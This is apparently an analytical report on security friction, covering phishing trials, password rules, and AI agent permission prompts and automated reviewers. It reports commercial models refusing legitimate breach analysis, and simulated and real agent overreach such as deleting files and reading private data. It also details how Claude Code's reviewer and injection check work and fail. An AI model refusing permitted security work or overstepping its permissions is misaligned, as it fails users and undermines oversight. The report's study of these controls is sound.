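In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, first tried to analyze a breach of its systems with leading commercial models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the models' guardrails blocked the analysis because it involved submitting real attack commands, and the providers could not distinguish responding to an attack from launching one. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

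Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Fortune (2026) notes that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had already spoken out against restricting them. But the company tried the restricted models first and switched only when those models refused its requests, as people are predicted to do.

Other security teams have done the same. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian article on AI models that refuse security work, describes teams that moved to open models on their own computers after repeated refusals. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, said these refusal policies push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models. Some teams have reasons other than friction to work locally. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense said his company searches for vulnerabilities on local systems so that the material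 never leaves its control. An undisclosed vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars, so Crowdfense might work this way even if the commercial models never refused.

Changing tools also takes time, which matters during an attack. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to incidents.

Employer bans can have a similar effect. *“Game Changer” or “Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintience”?* (2025) draws on interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom described secret use of generative AI where employers prohibited it. One tried not to use it but sometimes felt there was no choice, because finding a chat message during a meeting meant pressing a series of buttons while everyone waited. A ban burdens this person more than a sighted colleague, who can glance at the message. Another participant,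 who sometimes supervised other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to such use and expected to keep doing so.

Surveys suggest that breaking company rules on AI is common, but not that restrictions cause it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. Some may have had no approved tool, and others may not have known the policy at the time. In a survey reported in TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026), 60% of employees said they would accept the security risks of unapproved tools to work faster or meet deadlines, which doesn't show how many had done so.

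All of these cases involve refusals or bans. There seems to be no direct evidence that permission prompts make people switch agents, although switching would be easy. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 91.1% of developers used at least two agents and 73.8% used at least three. Developers also have other reasons to switch, since 73% chose models by task difficulty and 39% often reached a usage limit before finishing.

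Hugging Face had no setting that would have lifted the refusals, so its change of tools fits the earlier prediction that people switch tools when they can't change the settings. But the evidence comes from a few cases in security work, where the commercial models refuse unusually often.

### Dangerous requests among harmless ones

Anthropic's experiment also bears on whether harmless prompts make people less careful with dangerous ones. The prompt for the dangerous command differed from an ordinary prompt only in its text, and it followed a series of presumably routine prompts. Experiments with notifications and security warnings suggest that attention drops most when messages look alike, and the testers refused fewer commands as the session went on.

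But a tester who has answered 50 prompts has also been working for longer, and may be tired or bored. Separating the effect of the prompts from the effect of time would take a second group that worked for just as long but saw only a few prompts. Anthropic reports no such comparison, nor one in which the dangerous requests looked different from the rest.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person is less safe than one that refers five. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of when that would be true. Suppose people catch 17% of dangerous requests when they see few prompts and 5% when they see many, and that the 500 referrals include every dangerous action. People then stop more dangerous actions with the shorter list if it contains at least 30% of them. Five actions picked at random would include far fewer, so reducing prompts helps only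 if the system can tell reasonably well which actions are risky.

The evidence is consistent with the prediction, but it doesn't show that the harmless prompts themselves caused the decline.

### Whether people protect what is their own

Salerno and colleagues asked which permissions people would never grant an agent.

| Permission | Would never grant it |
|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
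| Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Full control of the system (root or "sudo" access) | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | 23.4% |

If people take most care when a loss would be visible and their own, deletion should rank higher, because a missing file is easy to notice and a leaked password may go unnoticed for months. But people can often undo a deletion, whereas nobody can take back a leaked password. One interviewee relied on backups and on Git, which keeps earlier versions of files. People may therefore care more about whether they can reverse a loss than whether they would see it.

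Users may be too confident that they can recover from damage. In 40% of the file-damage reports with a known outcome, the loss was permanent, such as personal files without a backup or work not yet saved in Git.

Many people are also less strict in practice than in what they say they would never allow. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 21% of developers often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review. That was the lowest share for any of the seven action types, so developers do seem to be more careful with secrets. The highest was 36%, for using the internet and connected services.

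Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This may be because people who approve everything run into more incidents.

Developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also approved more actions without close review in six of the seven action types. This could be an externality, since much of the harm would fall on other people, such as patients. But these developers would presumably also be held responsible for a failure, and the survey had no question about who they thought would bear the loss.

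If the prediction is right, people should catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands on their own machines. Anthropic's testers can't settle this, because none of them had anything of their own at risk. Nobody appears to have tested it.

### Work that people keep away from agents

People sometimes avoid using an agent because of the effort it takes. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 59% of developers said they worked without one when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. This effort includes explaining the task and repairing mistakes, so the answers don't show how much permission prompts contribute. 51% said they worked alone to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and fewer prompts would not change that reason.

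Prompts are most likely to disrupt long tasks. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's restrictions often made it impossible to leave an agent running in the background for long. Someone who expects the agent to stop ten minutes after they go home may never start the job. OpenAI doesn't say how often this happened.

Anthropic reports that business customers who used its automated reviewer submitted about 25% more code changes than those who didn't. This could be because prompts had been slowing work down, or because the most productive programmers were the first to adopt the reviewer. Anthropic doesn't describe any adjustment for the second possibility.

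The largest figure on people giving up on AI tools comes from a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries by WalkMe, a software company. Fortune reported in April 2026 that 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand. Fortune attributes this to fear of what would happen to their jobs if the tools worked too well. The 54% may include people who were fed up with restrictions, but the survey figure doesn't count them separately.

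The main surveys also miss the people who could say the most about abandoned work. Salerno and colleagues recruited people with experience of agents, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* covered only current users. A programmer who gave up on agents in the spring because of the prompts would not have qualified for the latter survey in August.

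## What reduces non-compliance: training, sanctions or lower cost

An employer that wants people to stop bypassing a security measure can train them, threaten them or reduce the effort the measure takes. The best field experiments have tested training and threats, but nearly all of them concern phishing emails. Someone who clicks on a fake invoice usually hasn't decided to break a rule, so these experiments are better evidence about attention than about deliberate workarounds.

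### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. The organisation divided the employees into five groups of nearly 4,000 and sent each employee eight simulated phishing emails between January and October 2023. Employees in the control group who clicked on the link saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, which used either text or an interactive exercise to give either general advice or advice about the email they had clicked on.

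Averaged over the ten emails used in the trial, 13.76% of the control group and 12.04% of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The four kinds of training page did about equally well, with average click rates between 11.9% and 12.2%. The choice of email mattered far more, since 1.8% of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% on one about vacation policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

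Even the small benefit may not have come from the lessons. The control group's error page didn't mention phishing, so the trained groups were also the only ones to learn that they had failed a test. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Fatigue doesn't seem to explain the low completion rate, because people finished repeat sessions about as often as first ones.

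The organisation's compulsory annual security course took more of people's time than a page they closed after a few seconds, and it appears to have achieved less. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken the course and how often they clicked. If anything, people who had taken it more recently clicked slightly more often. This part of the study was not randomised.

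Employees who had finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than those who had started one and left. But people chose whether to finish, and those who did may already have been more careful. Among people who received text pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. That result may also reflect differences between people who completed more sessions and those who completed fewer, although the researchers adjusted for earlier failures.

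Other trials give conflicting results on whether training helps at all. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training pages did not make them more resistant to phishing and could make them more susceptible. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews field experiments, including one in which Jensen, Dinger, Wright and Thatcher trained members of a university in 2017 and sent them a simulated phishing email ten days later. Mindfulness training worked better than further training in rules or none. This would make sense if the problem is attention, but the experiment involved only 355 people and doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

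Training has even less to offer employees who lend passwords to colleagues, because they usually know the rule already.

### A warning copied to the manager

The best field evidence on sanctions comes from a Swiss company with about 60,000 employees. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 4,554 of them to nine groups and sent each participant three simulated phishing emails over six weeks in 2021. Employees failed if they entered login details on the fake website.

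In the groups that faced a sanction, employees who failed for the first time received an email the next morning, copied to their manager. It warned that another failure would mean compulsory training. Those who failed again had a week to complete the training, and their manager had to check that they did. The company didn't tell people in the control group when they failed.

The table covers employees who failed at least one test.

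| Response to a failure | People | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning copied to the manager | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Training page and warning | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| Training email the next morning | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |

The warning reduced repeat failures, and adding a training page to it made no significant difference. But the warning also reminded people that phishing exists, and no group received a reminder alone, without training or a threat. The training email, which didn't mention consequences for a second failure, did about as well as the warning. Supervisors were supposed to enforce that training too, so its recipients may also have felt some pressure.

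Lain and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reminder. In 25 interviews, employees who had failed repeatedly could describe the signs of a phishing email, but said they were short of time and had too many messages. Most had closed the training page once they realised it was a test. Compulsory training for people who failed twice had no detectable benefit. The company promised some groups a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email, but those groups reported no more than the others.

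This was a mild sanction for a mistake. For deliberate violations, the evidence is mostly the surveys of employees' intentions, which disagree about whether formal punishment matters. A short calculation shows why it might not. Let *c* be the effort a measure takes and *b* its benefit to the employee, both in minutes. Let *r* be the chance that the employer detects a violation and *S* the penalty, also valued in minutes. An employee who weighs these things complies if

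*c* < *b* + *r* · *S*

Suppose encrypting a file takes ten minutes, the employee thinks the protection is worth two minutes of work, and the employer detects 1 violation in 500. To make encryption worthwhile, the penalty must be worse for the employee than losing 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours, of work. Software that encrypts the file in one minute would make encryption worthwhile without detection or punishment.

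### How governments dropped two password rules

Password rules are the clearest case of authorities removing a burdensome measure. For years, they advised organisations to make people change their passwords regularly and include several types of character. Bill Burr, who wrote influential US guidance in 2003, recommended a change every 90 days. According to University College London's *Human-centred security policy*, he admitted in 2017 that he had been "barking up the wrong tree".

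Britain changed its password advice in 2015. ITPro's *Should you heed GCHQ's password advice?* reports that GCHQ, the intelligence agency then responsible for the guidance, advised companies against forcing staff to change passwords every few months. Ciaran Martin, its head of cyber security, said complex passwords made life much harder for users but didn't usually stop attackers.

Emma W explained the reasoning in *The problems with forcing regular password expiry*, written in 2016 for the National Cyber Security Centre, which had taken over the work. A forced change is supposed to shut out an attacker who knows the old password. But people tend to choose a similar password or write the new one down, as the password studies had found. They may also reuse one from elsewhere, or forget the new one and need a reset. She concluded that frequent forced changes increased overall vulnerability.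 The centre recommended monitoring instead, such as showing users recent login attempts so they could report any that weren't theirs.

Research by Sasse's group contributed to the British change. In 2003, Brostoff and Sasse analysed login records from hundreds of users and recommended allowing ten password attempts instead of the three that many systems allowed. University College London quotes the centre's staff as saying that this study and the later work on authentication fatigue provided "evidence and encouragement" for the new guidance. The college was presenting its achievements to a national assessment of university research, so it had a reason to emphasise its influence. The staff also linked the research most directly to the limit on attempts, not to regular password changes. Martin did credit Sasse with calculating that following the old guidance was like remembering a new 600-digit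 number every month.

In the United States, NIST moved more gradually. Since at least 2017, its guidance had said that organisations "should not" require regular password changes or mixtures of character types, as quoted in a comment in a forum thread by riffraff, *NIST to forbid requirement of specific passwords character composition*. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) prohibited both practices by changing the wording to "shall not". An organisation must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

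The 2025 text also adds requirements. A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only protection, or eight if the user also needs something else to log in, such as a code. The organisation must check new passwords against a list of common and compromised ones, limit failed attempts and allow password managers. Users may have more to type, but they no longer have to invent a new password every few months, and the organisation does more of the security work.

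Removing a rule necessarily ends violations of it, so the change should be judged by whether accounts become less secure. The official documents give good reasons to expect that they don't, but no measurements from before and after the change. The closest comparison comes from the password diaries, in which strict rules led people to write down more passwords, while looser rules allowed some very weak ones. NIST's list of forbidden passwords addresses the problem of weak passwords without requiring anyone to change a good one.

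### Choosing 50 precautions out of 110

Organisations with a long list of requirements need to know which to drop. Since 2018, US defence contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information have had to follow 110 security precautions. In 2022, only about half had submitted a score for their progress, and those that had submitted one had implemented 30% of the precautions on average.

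In *A cost-benefit approach to optimizing security precaution adoption*, Barnir, Gandal and colleagues (2025) had six experts rate the benefit and cost of each of 110 precautions from 1 to 5. To value each precaution, they subtracted each expert's cost rating from the benefit rating, discarded the highest and lowest results and averaged the other four. The values added up to 86. The best 50 precautions accounted for 72 of that, so dropping the other 60 reduced the total by only 16%.

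Choosing by benefit alone worked much worse. The 44 precautions with the top benefit rating had about the same average value as the full list, because many of them also had high costs. A more cautious cut removed 34 precautions with a low benefit or a cost at least as high as the benefit, and left the total almost unchanged at 85.

The 16% is a loss of estimated value after costs, not a loss of security. The 60 dropped precautions had a combined value of 14, or about 0.23 each, so the experts rated their benefits slightly higher than their costs on average. Some may still prevent a lot of harm. A precaution rated 5 for both benefit and cost has a value of zero, as does one rated 1 for both, but dropping the first would remove much more protection.

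The calculation also assumes that one point of benefit is worth one point of cost and that each precaution works independently. The ranking was fairly stable, with at least 41 of the original 50 precautions staying in the top 50 when the researchers left out any one expert. But they didn't test whether contractors would comply with a shorter list. The contractors do the work while much of the benefit goes to the Department of Defense, so even a precaution with a high total value may not be worthwhile for the company implementing it.

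### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

With AI agents, an automated reviewer can spare the user most of the effort. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and Anthropic describes its steps as follows.

1. When the agent reads a file or web page, a separate check looks for hidden instructions. If it detects any, it attaches a warning telling the agent to treat the content as suspect.
2. Actions that only read or search run without review, and so do actions covered by the user's narrow standing rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.
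3. Edits to files in the project folder also run, since the user can inspect them afterwards.
4. Other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to a fast filter that leans towards blocking.
5. If the filter flags an action, the reviewer examines the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and decides.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. The reviewer also doesn't see what the agent has read, which makes it harder for hidden instructions to influence the review.

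More than twenty rules block the agent from destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security (for example by switching off logging), running untrusted code, and skipping the checks on shared systems. A few exceptions allow actions such as installing software the project already lists. The reviewer then considers what the user asked for. A request to "cancel my job" doesn't authorise the agent to delete whichever job has the most similar name, because that job could be someone else's. Some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, stay blocked even if the user asks for them.

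After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without trying to get around the block. Auto mode stops the agent and returns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the session ends.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on its employees' actual use, on 52 real cases of overreach and on 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside.

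| Type of error | Fast filter alone | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look prevents most wrong refusals but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepts this because, with the filter alone, the agent would constantly have to abandon harmless steps. If 1 action in 490 were dangerous, only about 2% of refusals would be right with the filter alone, compared with about 30% with the full review. A wrong refusal does limited damage, since the agent can usually find another way to continue.

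The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only cases that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged later, so it misses overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the errors Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

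### What a sandbox saves and what it takes to set up

Unlike prompts and automated reviewers, a sandbox doesn't depend on a tired user or a model's judgement. It removes more prompts when more of the work can be done inside it. An agent that edits copies of 50 spreadsheets may need no prompts, but one that has to fetch each spreadsheet from a company server could still need 50.

The setup work grows with the variety of tasks. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to give the agent safe access to one more folder or service. If answering a prompt takes 10 seconds, the setup has to prevent 90 prompts to make up that time. If each prompt also delays the work by a minute, preventing 13 is enough. For a service the agent will use only twice, answering the prompts is less trouble.

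A sandbox also doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones within the limits it sets. Once an agent has access to the mail server, the sandbox won't stop it from sending a file to the wrong person. Each added capability therefore reduces the number of prompts but makes the sandbox less protective.

Researchers have not yet found a way to enforce rules reliably without some burden on the user. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for three qualities: little effort for users, formally defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. None fully achieved all three.

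### An experiment with rules that users wrote themselves

Standing rules might combine low effort with control. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, a trip to the airport and planning for the rest of the journey.

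The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old timesheet
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- reading the user's bank transactions
- reading the user's private messages

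In the first design, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants first set four standing rules to "allow", "ask" or "never". The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

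| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the participant saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the design with the reviewer, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed nearly all the necessary actions in every design.

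The rules blocked little overreach because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules referred 199 cases of overreach to the participants, who approved 133. Another 15 cases ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31.

Choosing "ask" is understandable for a category such as spending, where "never" would have blocked the ride to the airport. But 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private information, which is harder to explain because everything the assistant tried to read in that category was overreach. They didn't know what requests would follow, so they may have wanted to keep their options open.

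It is unclear why people who had written rules then approved more. Haste is an unlikely reason, since they took about 9 seconds per prompt, compared with 8 for people who approved every action. The most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so received fewer prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest, but that can't explain why more overreach went through overall. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't ask them why.

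The groups may also have differed by chance. Yan added people to the third group after random assignment ended, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among those assigned at random. Only 16 of those people had written rules.

The result applies to this set of rules, not to every kind of advance decision. Its four categories are very coarse, and a rule such as "allow messages to my roommate" might have settled more cases. The time saved could also grow, because participants wrote their rules only once, in about half a minute. On a second day like the first, they would save around 45 seconds compared with approving everything.

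### Why Yan's participants refused so much

In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action refused about 60% of those that overreached, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. Yan's experiment made overreach much easier to catch, so its participants were not necessarily more careful.

Overreach was common, making up seven of the 18 actions, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of routine requests. Under the earlier rule for making as few mistakes as possible, a reviewer who knows that 7 in 18 requests are bad should refuse a request if the evidence is more than about 1.6 times as likely to come from a bad request as from a good one. If 1 in 50 is bad, that threshold rises to 49 times. The 18 prompts also took only about two minutes, which left little time for approval fatigue.

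Yan's participants had no other work to finish either. They were asked to make decisions as if they were supervising "a new assistant", so reviewing was their primary task. Before they started, they had answered eight questions about similar situations, including whether an assistant should read their private messages without being asked. The prompts used plain language, such as "Read your private messages", which takes no technical knowledge to understand. A programmer, by contrast, may have to work out what a shell command does while waiting to continue with something else.

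Refusal also means something different in the two experiments. A person who approves $12 travel insurance may want it. But in the group with standing rules, participants approved 24 of 56 actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They may have reconsidered, or found it easier to say yes once the assistant was asking.

### Whether fewer prompts hide the risk

Reducing friction can make an organisation look more secure without making it so. Someone who no longer sees an AI agent's prompts won't complain about them or switch them off, but the agent may still be doing harmful things. According to Michael and Roesner, commercial agents often leave users to choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that offer little transparency or control. Nobody is watching when a reviewer makes a mistake, and a weakness in one reviewer affects everyone who relies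 on it.

People may also give the agent more unattended work, which creates more chances for something to go wrong. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

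The main reply is that user approval was already providing little protection. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands. If users miss the same share and the reviewer misses 11%, an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before more got through than under user approval. If the reviewer misses 17%, it would have to attempt about five times as many. Approval prompts can also hide risk, because they leave a record of human approval even when nobody read the request. Yan's participants felt equally in control in all three designs, although the protection differed.

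The reply is weaker for people who read carefully. An automated reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions lets more through than a user who misses half, if the agent attempts about three times as many under automated review. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action, and doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of critical systems.

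Some users keep approval prompts for the work they worry about most. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switched out of auto mode and checked each action himself when an agent could change live systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, had set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their examples don't show how common such habits are.

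Making approval harder may even help for those rare actions. Some login systems used to show a code on the computer and ask the user to confirm on their phone that it matched. Attackers who had stolen a password would keep sending requests until the user approved one just to stop them. NIST no longer accepts this method and requires the user to transfer the code from one device to the other, which they can't do without looking at it. An agent could similarly make the user type a database's name before deleting it. If it required this for every file it opened, people would soon look for a way to turn the check off.
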